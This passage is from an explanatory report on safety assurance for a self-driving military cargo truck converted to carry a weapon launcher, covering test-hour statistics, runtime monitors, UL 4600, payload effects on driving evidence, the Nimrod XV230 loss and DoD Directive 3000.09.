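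AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples, but some driving systems learn to steer by trial and error, usually in simulation. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to these systems by treating the simulator as the source of data. The simulator must reproduce the vehicle's motion accurately, cover the operating domain and give the software the same kind of inputs as the real sensors. A training plan and separate test plans replace fixed collections of images. The paper's example is a small simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal with energy to spare on at least 60 per cent of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in danger zones. The example demonstrates the method, but an army would need a far higher success rate for a truck driving among soldiers.

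### Why a good detector can still drive badly

Imrie and colleagues point out that a single steering command is hard to call safe or unsafe because its effect depends on the commands before and after it. Detector scores have a similar problem.

Suppose a team reads the requirement to detect signs in 95 per cent of frames as an average over all signs. At 40 kilometres an hour the truck takes about 7 seconds to cover 80 metres, so a camera taking ten frames a second captures each sign about 72 times. One detector misses 5 per cent of frames at random. The chance that it misses ten particular frames in a row is 0.05 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 10 trillion, so the truck will practically always stop. A second detector recognises 19 signs out of 20 in every frame but never recognises the twentieth, which has a bullet hole in it. It also scores 95 per cent, but the truck drives past one sign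 in 20.

False detections show the same effect. At ten frames a second, a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour, so an error rate just under 1 per cent gives almost 360 phantom signs an hour. The planner could ignore any sign that doesn't appear in three successive frames. If the errors were independent, about 0.036 phantoms an hour would get through, or one every 28 hours. But a red poster that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next two as well. Waiting for three frames also means the truck travels about 2 metres further before it reacts to a real sign.

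Engineers can therefore learn little about driving from a component score until they know how the errors cluster and what the rest of the software does with them. Tests on recorded images also leave out the effects of the software's own steering, because the camera follows the original driver's path whatever the software would have done. On a moving truck, a small steering error changes the next image, and a series of such errors can take the truck to a position that the recordings never covered. Engineers call a test "closed-loop" when the software's commands affect the images it receives next. Black and Koopman's results from a semi-autonomous car also support testing the whole vehicle as well as its parts.

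Closed-loop tests can run on a track, in a simulator, or in a mixture of the two where real components feed a simulated world. Paterson and colleagues report that the pedestrian-braking study stressed the value of evaluation in simulation alongside the requirements for the detector. For the army, a supplier's detection score is a reason to continue to vehicle tests, and approval should rest on the results of those tests.

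### How many hours of driving are enough?

Suppose the army wants evidence that its truck has no more than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours. Let λ be the true average number of dangerous failures per hour, and assume that λ is constant and failures are independent. If we divide T hours of testing into n very short intervals, each has a failure probability of λT/n. The probability of no failures in T hours is then (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λT) as the intervals get shorter.

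The army can reject the idea that the truck is too dangerous if such a truck would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. This gives the condition

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, or T ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

With λ = 1/10,000, the truck must drive for about 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure. The earlier example of one hazard in 100,000 hours would require about 300,000 hours of driving. The 95 per cent confidence level means that a truck that misses the target has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It isn't the probability that this truck is safe, which also depends on what the army knew beforehand.

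A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 hours, because the probability of no more than one failure, e^(−λT)(1 + λT), falls to 0.05 when λT is about 4.74. The army should choose between the two tests before it starts. If it plans to stop at 30,000 hours when there have been no failures but continue to 47,000 after a single failure, a truck whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

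Completing 30,000 hours would take one truck more than three years of driving day and night, or ten trucks just over a year at eight hours a day. Such a test might be feasible once, but the result applies only to the software, hardware and mix of conditions tested, and only if someone noticed every dangerous failure.

A software update immediately weakens the evidence from testing. Fully testing six releases a year would take 180,000 hours of driving, enough to keep more than 20 trucks running nonstop. The army could carry over some evidence if the supplier showed that a release changed only, say, the format of a log file. But retraining a model can alter its response to almost any image, and nobody can work out the consequences from a list of changed lines of code. Even a repair after a failed test produces a new system, so under the simple calculation, the count of test hours restarts at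 zero.

New terrain has a similar effect. If the truck drove only 300 of its 30,000 hours in deep mud, all without a failure, the record supports a claim of no more than about one failure per 100 hours in mud. The other 29,700 hours strengthen that claim only if the army can argue that mud presents the same difficulties as gravel.

Other evidence has to make up the shortfall. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates under a Dstl contract, combine real and simulated trials with evidence of how the supplier developed the component. They also have engineers write down "defeaters", or reasons why a claim may be wrong, and answer each one. For the truck, one defeater would be that the trials included too little mud. This makes the gaps visible, but the strength of the combined evidence remains partly a matter of judgement.

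### What a runtime monitor can prove

Engineers can limit the damage learned software can do without proving that the software is safe. They can add a runtime monitor, a simpler and separately checked component that overrides the driving system before it leaves safe limits. The best-known arrangement is Simplex, which Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and 2000s. A 2014 poster by Barron Associates, an engineering firm working for the US Air Force, shows the parts. An advanced controller, which does not need certification, normally steers the vehicle. A certified monitor checks its behaviour, and a certified fallback controller takes over when a check fails.

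Bloomfield and colleagues divide the monitor's work among three guards, one each for the environment, the component's health and the component's behaviour. On the truck, the first could check for fog thicker than the operating domain allows, the second for a frozen camera image, and the third for a command that would bring the truck too close to an obstacle.

The third check shows what a proof can achieve. Let d be the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, v the truck's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration that the brakes can guarantee. If the truck holds its speed during the delay, it needs a distance of

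vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 40 kilometres an hour, or 11.1 metres a second, with a delay of 0.4 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, this is 4.4 + 15.4, or about 20 metres.

The monitor must brake before d equals that distance, because the truck keeps moving between checks. At every check, it calculates the worst position and speed the truck could reach before the next one. If the truck could still stop from there, the monitor lets the learned software continue. Otherwise, it applies the brakes. If the truck starts in a state from which it can stop in time, every permitted command keeps it in such a state, and so does braking. By induction, the truck never hits a stationary obstacle that the monitor can detect, whatever the learned software commands. The proof doesn't depend on how the neural network works.

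The monitor needs correct values for the distance to an obstacle, d, and the truck's deceleration, a. On mud that halves the deceleration, the stopping distance grows to about 35 metres, and a monitor still set for 20 metres will brake too late. To stop within 20 metres, the truck would have to slow to about 29 kilometres an hour. Off-road, d is harder to get right than a. If the monitor gets d from the same learned detector, it will miss whatever the detector misses. A simple radar or laser check for anything in the way is more independent, but it may stop the truck for tall grass and overlook a ditch. People also move, so the monitor needs a limit on how fast someone could step into the truck's path.

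A good monitor can considerably reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the learned software issues no dangerous commands in 300 hours of driving, and the monitor catches all 300 dangerous commands that testers inject. By the rule of three, these results support limits, each with about 95 per cent confidence, of one dangerous command per 100 hours and one missed command in 100. Multiplying the limits gives at most about one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, after only a few hundred hours of driving. The combined confidence is only about 90 per cent, because either test could mislead. A more serious problem is that the multiplication assumes the monitor is just as likely to catch the software's real errors as the injected ones, which is false if fog blinds both the software and the monitor.

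Monitors are also easier to build for some functions than for others. Barron Associates planned one at each level of a drone's control system, with assume-guarantee contracts as the checks. The attitude-control contract lists stability and accurate tracking of commands. For mission planning, its poster has "TBD" for both the assumptions and the guarantees, and it describes the cascade of interacting monitors as highly complex. For the truck, the army can state precisely what counts as stopping in time but would struggle to write a check for whether a route is sensible. A monitor that brakes in every uncertain situation would meet its guarantee even if the truck never reached its destination.

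### What UL 4600 requires, and what happens in service

The American standard UL 4600 covers the whole safety case. It appeared in 2020, and the third edition added autonomous lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard contains criteria for judging a safety case but lets the developer choose the form of the case, as *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains. Much of the standard consists of prompts, which list things a developer might have overlooked. The vehicle doesn't have to cope with every item, but the developer must argue that the risk from each is acceptable.

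UL (2023) explains in its statement of scope that a developer who excludes a condition from the operating domain must argue that the exclusion is itself safe. If the developer excludes snow, for example, the safety case must still show that the vehicle can end its journey safely when snow falls unexpectedly on the way, and that such snowfalls will be rare enough. This rule is particularly useful for the truck, because an army that excluded deep mud would have to explain how the truck recognises mud and what it does next.

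UL 4600, however, is written for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its scope excludes whether a remote operator can take over safely, and any safety credit for a person who watches the vehicle and intervenes. The army approved its cargo truck partly because an operator could stop it. UL 4600 covers whether the truck responds properly to the stop command, but the army would need a separate argument that the operator will notice the danger and send the command in time.

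The standard also requires monitoring after the vehicle enters service. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) attaches measurements to the claims in a safety case so that the developer learns when a claim may have become false. Lagging measurements, such as crashes and near misses, show the risk directly but accumulate slowly. Leading measurements, such as how often the software fails to detect people, are available earlier and are used to predict the risk. If a measurement crosses its limit, the operator may have to ground the fleet until engineers find the cause.

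Wagner and Carlan accept that a developer will lack enough lagging data when the first vehicles enter service. They would allow deployment based on testing, sound engineering, a good safety culture and a commitment to monitoring, and they call a demand for conclusive proof that early unrealistic. The number of testing hours needed for such proof supports their view. But they work for Edge Case Research, the parent company of Fratrik's firm, which helps developers deploy such vehicles. Their approach also exposes people near the first vehicles to risk while the evidence builds up, and Hawkins and colleagues note that the people who bear a risk are often not those who decide to accept it. An army could reduce the exposure by keeping the first trucks on closed routes, but it would then collect evidence mainly about closed routes.

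### From civilian roads to military terrain

Civilian standards cover more than driving on marked roads. UL's examples include a car parking in a field among cows and hay bales, and a crowd around a burning building with fire hoses across the street. UL's *Intent and key principles* also mentions mining, farming and light drones, and says later standards are expected to adapt UL 4600 to particular products. The methods therefore transfer well to military vehicles, but results transfer only to the extent that military conditions match those in which the results were obtained.

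A change in the mix of terrain can be enough to spoil a good record. Suppose a driving system has one dangerous failure in 50,000 hours on paved roads and one in 1,000 hours on dirt tracks. A civilian operator who drives on paved roads 95 per cent of the time sees an overall rate of

0.95/50,000 + 0.05/1,000 = 0.000069 per hour,

or one failure in about 14,500 hours. An army that spends 80 per cent of its time on dirt tracks sees 0.2/50,000 + 0.8/1,000 = 0.000804, or one in about 1,240 hours. The software is identical, but the risk is more than 11 times as high. If the civilian operator recorded results separately for each surface, the army could do this calculation in advance. A single total for all roads would hide the problem.

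Fratrik describes huge mining trucks that have no cab and drive largely by themselves, off public roads, in a zone that keeps people and other vehicles away. He compares this to keeping friendly troops clear of an uncrewed vehicle in battle. Years of safe operation there are good evidence about brakes, steering and path-following on rough ground, but weak evidence that a truck will detect a soldier lying in the grass, because the zone exists to prevent that encounter. Fratrik adds that military ground vehicles often combine mature, commercially available sensors and controls with perception and planning software from research projects, so evidence from civilian use is weakest for the newest parts.

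The calculation of testing hours assumes that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate. GPS jamming can violate both assumptions, because an enemy chooses when and where it happens and a single jammer can affect every truck in a convoy at once. Driving 30,000 hours without a failure on a good signal would not show how the system drives when the signal is jammed. UL 4600 covers inaccurate and misleading sensor data, but apart from requiring a security plan and including some prompts, it leaves information security to other standards.

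The army can test the loss of GPS directly. Suppose that, without a signal, the truck estimates its position from its wheels and motion sensors, and the error grows by 1 metre for every 100 metres travelled. If the truck has a metre to spare on each side of the track, it can rely on that estimate for only 100 metres before it needs cameras or lasers to find the edges. A false signal is more dangerous than a missing one, because the truck may continue at full speed in the wrong place. A monitor that uses the same receiver would receive the same false position, so the monitor needs an independent check of the truck's position.

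Driving without lights mostly affects the data. Images from civilian roads at night usually include headlights, street lamps and reflective signs, so a good score in the category "dark" may not indicate how well the system drives on an unlit track. If the army fits thermal cameras, the old images no longer match the sensor and fail AMLAS's condition that data be relevant. Paterson and colleagues allow developers to start from a model trained for another vehicle, which can greatly reduce the training needed, but the new model still has to pass its own verification on thermal images. Lasers and radar work in the dark, but an enemy may detect their emissions. If a commander orders the crew to switch them off, the monitor loses the sensors on which its proof relies.

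## How can fitting the weapon undo the driving evidence?

Fitting a launcher can change many of the conditions that the driving evidence depends on at once, whereas switching off the lasers removes only one. Changes in the truck's battery voltage, its radio reception or its operator's attention are harder to notice than a change in its weight, and the driving software may appear to run normally throughout.

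The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) reported that projects to mount weapons on uncrewed vehicles had "revealed new or additional risk in the control of the weapons". Its example was a weapon that strikes a target that has stopped being hostile, a change that a person might have recognised. The weapon can also affect the driving, as in the example of the cargo truck with its new launcher, which uses invented figures but standard physics.

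### Weight, height and recoil

The truck's approval allows two tonnes of payload. A launcher can stay within that limit and still make the truck easier to tip over. In a bend of radius r at speed v, the truck has a sideways acceleration a = v²/r. This tends to roll the truck over its outer wheels with a moment of mah, where m is its mass and h is the height of its centre of gravity. Its weight resists with a moment of mgt/2, where t is the track width, the distance between the left and right wheels. The truck starts to tip when the two moments are equal, which gives

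a/g = t/(2h).

Mass cancels out of the rollover calculation, so a weight limit alone can't prevent a rollover. With a track width of 1.9 metres and a centre of gravity 1.0 metre above the ground, the truck tips at a lateral acceleration of 0.95 g. If the launcher raises the centre of gravity to 1.3 metres, the truck tips at 0.73 g. In a truck that weighs six tonnes empty, replacing two tonnes of cargo with a launcher of the same weight has this effect if the launcher's centre of gravity is 1.2 metres higher than the cargo's was, which is plausible for a raised launcher. In a bend with a radius of 15 metres, the tipping speed falls from about 43 to 37 kilometres an hour, which is below the approved top speed of 40.

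The formula applies to a rigid vehicle on level ground. On a real truck, the springs and tyres let the body lean outwards, which lowers both limits. A track that slopes away from the bend lowers them too. If the tyres can hold the road up to 0.8 g, the cargo truck slides before it can tip, but the launcher truck tips first. A year of cargo runs might therefore include several harmless slides and no rollovers, without showing that the launcher truck could roll over in the same conditions.

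The balance also changes as the launcher fires. If firing the left-side missiles leaves the truck's centre of gravity 10 centimetres right of the middle, the truck tips at 0.65 g in a left-hand bend and at 0.81 g in a right-hand bend. A launcher that weighs four tonnes instead of two would exceed the approved weight and lengthen the stopping distance. If the brakes rather than the tyres limit deceleration, it falls from 4 to 3.2 metres per second squared. The truck then needs about 24 metres instead of 20 to stop from 40 kilometres an hour, so a runtime monitor set for the cargo truck would brake too late.

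The truck's motion sensors can record warning signs such as more body lean, wider turns and longer stopping distances. The army can limit speed in bends while the launcher is raised, set a maximum centre-of-gravity height in the approval, and measure each payload on a tilting platform.

Recoil also breaks the assumption that a parked truck stays still and its sensors register nothing. A gun that fires a 0.4-kilogram shell at 1,000 metres a second gives the vehicle 400 kilogram-metres a second of momentum, plus a contribution from the propellant gas. An eight-tonne truck free to roll would gain 0.05 metres a second from each shot. Brakes can easily hold the truck on firm ground, but perhaps not on ice. A missile leaving an open rail pushes the truck much less because its exhaust carries away most of the momentum.

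The effect on the motion sensors may be harder to notice. If a shock exceeds a sensor's range, the sensor cuts off the peak of the sharp push but records the slower return in full, which leaves an error in the truck's estimated speed. Suppose each shot adds an error of 0.025 metres a second. After 20 shots, a parked truck's estimated speed is half a metre a second, and its estimated position drifts by 5 metres every 10 seconds. Software can reset the estimated speed to zero when the wheels are locked and not sliding. Repeated shocks can also turn a camera in its mount. A turn of half a degree shifts the apparent position of a person 50 metres away by 44 centimetres. Shock-absorbing mounts reduce this problem, and an alignment check after firing can detect any remaining misalignment.

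### Smoke, blocked views and radio noise

A launch can blind several sensors at once, whereas tests in fog and dust assume that poor visibility comes from outside the vehicle and affects each sensor differently. If smoke covers both the camera and the laser, they fail together after every launch. Taking the middle of three readings then no longer protects the truck, because only the radar may still be right. The Department of Defense advises designers to minimise failures with a common cause when they lead to high or serious risks.

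A launch can disrupt the driving sensors in several ways. The flash can briefly turn a camera image white, ground heated by the exhaust may resemble a person in a thermal image, and smoke can reflect the laser like a wall. A monitor that reacts correctly to the apparent wall will keep the truck from moving, even though the launch has just revealed its position and the operator wants to leave. Shutters, better sensor positions and a radar reduce these problems. Fire control can also signal the driving system before a launch so that it saves a map of its surroundings while the view is clear. The map soon goes out of date, because a person walking at 1.5 metres a second can move 30 metres during 20 seconds of smoke.

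Even when nobody fires it, the launcher may block part of the view the driving system had when the supplier tested it. A launcher 1.5 metres wide and 1 metre behind a roof-mounted laser scanner blocks about 74 degrees, a fifth of the full circle. The scanner reports no fault because it is working properly. If the software treats a missing reflection as empty space, the truck could reverse out of its firing site and hit a soldier standing behind it.

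The supplier can prevent this by marking the blocked area as unknown, so the truck won't enter it until another sensor has checked it. If the launcher rotates, the blocked area moves with it, so the driving system needs the launcher's current direction. The supplier can also define a space around the sensors that no payload may enter. Mounting extra cameras on the launcher restores the view, but those cameras need their own evidence.

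Radio interference from the weapon can stop the truck receiving GPS signals and commands as well as it did in its trials. GPS signals arrive with a power of about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A launcher may carry a 10-watt transmitter, which is 10¹⁷ times as powerful, so designers have to keep all but a tiny fraction of its output away from the GPS receiver. The faults are intermittent. For example, the truck's estimated position may jump or a stop command may be lost each time the launcher transmits. Engineers can link these faults to the transmissions only if both systems record events with synchronised clocks.

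Interference can also travel from the vehicle to the weapon. Strong radio signals can set off some electrically fired explosives, so a new radio or radar for the driving system may affect ammunition safety. Designers can separate the antennas, filter and shield the circuits, or have the transmitters operate at different times. They need to test the complete vehicle with everything switched on, because the launcher's metal body changes how the existing antennas transmit and receive.

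### Shared power, computers and clocks

Partitioning keeps faults from spreading, but a payload can also disturb the driving system when nothing has failed. Suppose the truck has a 24-volt supply with a resistance of 0.02 ohms in the battery and cables. When the launcher's motor starts, it draws 300 amperes, which lowers the voltage by 6 volts to 18. If the driving computer restarts below 20 volts, the driving software stops even though the battery, the motor and the computer all meet their specifications. The log may record only an unexplained restart. A separate battery, or a converter that keeps the computer's voltage steady, removes this particular problem.

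The weapon's software can also delay the driving system if the two share a computer. If target tracking uses the same processor as obstacle detection and slows detection by 0.2 seconds, the truck, moving at 40 kilometres an hour, travels another 2.2 metres before it starts to brake. The supplier's tests would not reveal this delay because they were run without target tracking. The Department of Defense recommends partitioning safety-significant software physically and functionally where appropriate. A timer that reports missed deadlines would show whether the partitioning works.

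Engineers also have to synchronise the driving system's clock with fire control's and consider what happens if synchronisation fails. If the clocks differ by a tenth of a second while the truck turns at 20 degrees a second, fire control uses a heading that is wrong by 2 degrees. Fire control can detect stale data only if the clocks agree. The driving system may never have needed such precise time outside its own computer.

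### One heading for driving and aiming

Using the driving system's position and heading to aim the weapon saves an extra set of sensors. However, the supplier showed only that this information was accurate enough for driving. If the heading is wrong by 0.5 degrees, the truck would drift about 17 centimetres off course over the next 20 metres, and its cameras would normally correct the drift long before that. For a point 2 kilometres away, the same error gives a sideways displacement of

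2,000 × tan(0.5°) ≈ 17 metres.

A missile that finds its own target might correct for this, but an unguided shell could not.

This affects later updates as well as the first integration. Suppose a new release of the driving software saves computing time by allowing the heading error to grow from 0.2 to 0.5 degrees. The truck still passes every driving test, but the displacement at 2 kilometres increases from 7 to 17 metres. The launcher's supplier therefore needs to check an update that was harmless for the cargo truck. The launcher can also cause heading errors, because its steel can deflect a magnetic compass and its raised arm can block a GPS antenna.

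Operators may notice the fault only when fire control places a known landmark in the wrong position. The driving system should send an error limit with each heading, so that fire control can reject headings too inaccurate for aiming. A separate heading sensor for the weapon offers more protection, unless both sensors depend on the same GPS signal and an enemy jams it.

### The operator and the enemy

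After the conversion, the remote operator who is supposed to stop the truck in an emergency may also have to search for targets, confirm permission to fire and watch the launcher's status. If the operator looks at the weapon display for five seconds, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels 56 metres in that time.

The effect on the driving evidence can be large. Suppose the driving software needs the operator's help once every 100 hours. If an attentive operator succeeds 99 times out of 100, one dangerous failure occurs every 10,000 hours. If an operator busy with the weapon succeeds 90 times out of 100, one occurs every 1,000 hours, which is ten times the risk, although the software has not changed and no component has failed. This increase would appear in trials as late interventions and missed warnings, but only if the operators also performed their weapon tasks.

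The Department of Defense recommends common controls and displays for similar functions, such as manual override and ending a mission. This is easy to overlook when the truck and the launcher come from different suppliers. A button labelled "abort" might stop the truck on one console and cancel a launch on the other. The army could assign a second operator to the weapon or forbid weapon tasks while the truck is moving, but it would then lose some of the staff savings that made an uncrewed vehicle attractive.

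People near the truck may try to capture it or tamper with it, so it may be wrong to assume they are only obstacles. A truck that reliably stops for pedestrians also stops for an enemy who steps into its path, and two parked cars can keep it there. The army might accept that risk for a cargo of water but probably not for missiles. The enemy could also move a camera or load new software through a maintenance socket, then let the truck continue. The only sign might be an unexplained stop or a camera that no longer lines up with the laser.

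With separate cryptographic keys for driving and firing, someone who took control of the truck would not automatically control the weapon. Seals and software that checks its own digital signature can reveal some kinds of tampering. Until someone makes those checks after a suspicious stop, the old test results may not apply to the system now on the truck.

### Why stopping may be unsafe

A driverless car usually stops when it can't continue safely, because most of the danger comes from its movement. Stopping an armed truck removes the danger of a collision but leaves the danger from the weapon. For example, a missile that received a launch command but didn't leave its rail could still ignite while a recovery team approaches. Stopping may also leave the truck in a bad place, such as in view of the enemy, across the only road out or behind another launcher that is about to fire.

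The Department of Defense advises people to treat an unmanned system as unsafe until they can verify that it is in a safe state. If the truck loses its radio link and stops, the operator can't verify the launcher's state from a distance, so someone may have to walk up to it without knowing whether it is armed. Stopping therefore creates a new hazard for the army, even though the driving system has done what its supplier promised.

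Stops can also be frequent. If ten trucks each drive eight hours a day and make one protective stop per 100 hours of driving, the fleet averages 0.8 stops a day. If a recovery team needs two hours to reach each truck, launchers stand unattended for an average total of 1.6 hours a day. During the cargo trials, the army would have counted these stops as successes because the trucks avoided hitting anyone. To reuse the results, it has to find out where each truck stopped and for how long, which the records may not include.

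The truck could instead drive slowly to a safer place. The department recommends that operators be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission. But driving on with a failed sensor endangers people along the way, and a truck that returns with an armed launcher can endanger the depot. The department is also concerned about unsafe returns to base.

The choice depends on the state of the weapon. If the launcher is locked and has no power, stopping is almost as safe as it was when the truck carried cargo, apart from the risk of theft. This supports the department's advice to load and energise weapons as late as possible. If the launcher is armed, it may be better to cut the firing circuit before the truck stops, or to keep moving until the truck reaches a guarded area. Four types of driving fault and three weapon states already give 12 combinations to examine. The driving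 system also needs a reliable report of the weapon's state, which may be missing when a shared fault has affected both systems. For those cases, the army needs a response that is acceptable in any weapon state.

### How driving can turn the weapon towards people

If the gun is fixed relative to the truck, every turn of the truck also turns the gun, so driving alone can point a safely aimed gun in a dangerous direction. When the driving system steers 20 degrees to the left to avoid a fallen tree, the gun's line of fire moves by about 180 metres at a distance of 500 metres, and may now cross a group of friendly soldiers. Driving over a bump can also raise the barrel so that a shot passes over the earth bank that was supposed to stop it.

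Stabilising the gun so that it keeps pointing in the same compass direction solves that problem, but as the truck turns beneath it, the gun may end up pointing at the truck's own sensor mast. The Department of Defense therefore needs two protections that depend on the vehicle's movement in different ways. The protection that prevents a weapon from firing into its own vehicle depends on the angle between the gun and the truck. The protection that reduces the chance of firing on friendly or unintended targets depends on the gun's direction over the ground and the truck's location.

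A safe firing direction can become unsafe even when the truck drives in a straight line. The gun may point at a hill when the truck sets off, but after 50 metres the hill may no longer stand between the gun and a village. Fire control therefore has to recalculate the permitted directions as the truck moves, using recent data. If the truck turns at 20 degrees a second and the heading data is half a second old, the calculated directions are off by 10 degrees, which is 88 metres at a distance of 500 metres.

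The simplest measure is to keep the weapon unloaded and its firing circuit open while the truck drives. If the army wants to fire on the move, fire control needs advance notice of turns. The path planner might also have to reject some routes because of where they would point the gun. In the cargo trials, any route that avoided obstacles and stayed on the track was acceptable, so those trials provide no evidence about whether the planner can reject routes on this basis.

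### Functions that pass alone and fail together

A feature interaction, in software engineering, occurs when two functions work properly on their own but interfere with each other when used together. An early study of the problem in self-driving software is *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures Using Many-Objective Search* (2018), by Raja Ben Abdessalem and colleagues. They examined two versions of an industrial system with four functions: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. Each function could issue commands, and another part of the software decided which ones reached the car's brakes and accelerator.

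The researchers ran the system in a simulator and used a search program to choose the test scenarios. The program favoured scenarios that came close to breaking a safety requirement, exercised different parts of the decision software, and made one function's command override another's with a worse result. Using all three criteria found more than twice as many interaction failures as searching only for code coverage or only for safety violations. Engineers who knew the system said the failures revealed real faults, which they had not found by analysing the functions and their requirements.

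In a later study, *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (2020), Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used a program to try to correct such faults by changing the rules that choose between commands and testing each change on the whole system. It resolved the known interaction failures in two industrial systems, each with four functions, in less than 16 hours. The reliability of such a repair depends on the test scenarios, because a new rule may cause a failure that none of them reveals.

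Both studies support testing the truck and the launcher together, but they don't show how often armed vehicles would fail. All four functions belonged to one car and competed for the same controls, whereas a launcher can also affect the truck through its balance, battery or operator. A simulator will reveal those effects only if someone has modelled them. The comparison with other search methods measures how well a method finds faults, but it doesn't measure how many remain.

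Engineers use a search program because there are so many combinations to test. Suppose the driving system has six functions and the launcher has four. There are 24 pairs with one function from each system, and neither supplier could have tested any of them without the other's system. There are also 96 groups of three that include functions from both systems. In one such group, obstacle avoidance might make the truck swerve, launcher stabilisation might draw more power to keep the launcher steady, and power management might compensate by reducing the supply to the steering. Testing any two of these functions together might miss the problem.

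Clear priorities can prevent some conflicts between driving and fire control, but not all conflicts have one right answer. Fire control may need the truck to stand still while a missile leaves the rail, even as the driving system needs to move the truck to avoid a collision. The missile may leave on the wrong course if driving always takes priority, and the collision may damage a truck full of missiles if fire control always does. Engineers can reduce the conflict by having the system check for approaching vehicles before it allows a launch, and by making the period when the truck can't move as short as possible.

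### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The history of the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft, shows how modifications can combine into a fatal hazard even without artificial intelligence. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that two warnings came within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling and that the aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

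The official account is *The Nimrod Review* (2009), from a two-year inquiry that Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led for the defence secretary. Its executive summary, reproduced online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, identifies design flaws from three periods. In about 1969, the manufacturer fitted a duct for hot air from the engines. In about 1979, the manufacturer's successor added a cooling pack, which extended the hot-air system. In about 1989, the successor made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature. By then, fuel that escaped during refuelling could reach a duct that was about 400 degrees Celsius.

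The inquiry was certain that the hot duct ignited the fuel, but less certain where the fuel came from. Haddon-Cave thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source, and a leak from a fuel coupling the next most likely. Investigators had photographs and recording equipment from the crash site, but the enemy's presence cut short their examination and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Haddon-Cave also considered the original duct a design flaw in its own right. The later modifications created new ways for fuel to come into contact with heat, but because of that original flaw, the case is an imperfect example of parts that were safe alone and dangerous together.

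The Royal Air Force had been warned that fuel could reach a hot pipe. FlightGlobal reported that tests of another version of the Nimrod had identified this risk in the mid-1980s, but that nobody took corrective action on XV230's version. The earlier military Board of Inquiry criticised an "overly optimistic" assessment of the danger of placing fuel and hot-air components in the same compartment. It also listed a failure to recognise the full implications of successive changes to the fuel system. An army that fits different payloads to the same type of truck therefore has a reason to share hazard findings between versions, even if each version is approved separately.

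The aircraft also had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the defence ministry's Nimrod team prepared between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards in its part of the work "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". These included H73, the fire hazard from the hot duct. The ministry's team later wrongly rated it "tolerable", and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without reading the reports. According to the review, a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

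One reason for the poor work was that many people believed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence, but flights without refuelling could not show whether fuel would overflow during refuelling and reach the duct. Haddon-Cave also describes how heavier use from the late 1990s, ageing equipment and organisational cuts added to the risk. The cargo truck's successful year has the same limitation as the flights without refuelling, because no hazard that needs a launcher could have occurred during it.

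## When does navigation become part of the attack?

Approving the driving system separately from the weapon payload assumes that moving can be separated from attacking. The boundary looks clear on the converted cargo truck, because one supplier's software drives the truck and another's fires the weapon. But some vehicles move to find a target, and an attack drone moves to hit one, so an authority that approves the drone's navigation system also approves part of the attack.

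### Where American policy draws the line

American policy on this boundary is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...", even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

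Neither definition mentions movement, so a truck that drives itself across a desert is still semi-autonomous if it launches guided missiles only at targets a soldier has picked. A gun bolted to the ground is autonomous if it picks its own targets.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous, as well as mines, cyber tools, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It therefore doesn't cover the cargo truck, but adding a guided-missile launcher would bring the truck under the directive even with the same driving software. A launcher for unguided rockets would be a harder case, because the directive's statement of purpose includes remotely operated armed platforms, while its exclusions remove the rockets.

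The directive applies two boundaries to an armed vehicle. The narrow one, target selection, determines who must approve the weapon. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapon systems before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. This review is not required for semi-autonomous systems, or for weapons that defend an uncrewed vehicle against equipment such as incoming drones, provided an operator supervises them and can intervene. Under those conditions, the truck could carry an automatic gun for its defense without the senior officials' approval.

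The broad boundary applies to testing, so the department must test the whole weapon system. The directive uses the department's dictionary definition of that term, which has long included a weapon's means of delivery. The driving system can therefore be part of what testers examine even if it is irrelevant to the truck's classification.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department has never specified what level is appropriate. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people believe it does. Horowitz (2025), who led the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, corrects this belief in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

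### A truck that drives to a firing point

In the simplest of four cases, an officer marks a firing point on a map and the truck drives there, stops and reports its position. Soldiers then choose a target, aim the missile and fire it. The driving system needs a destination but no information about the target.

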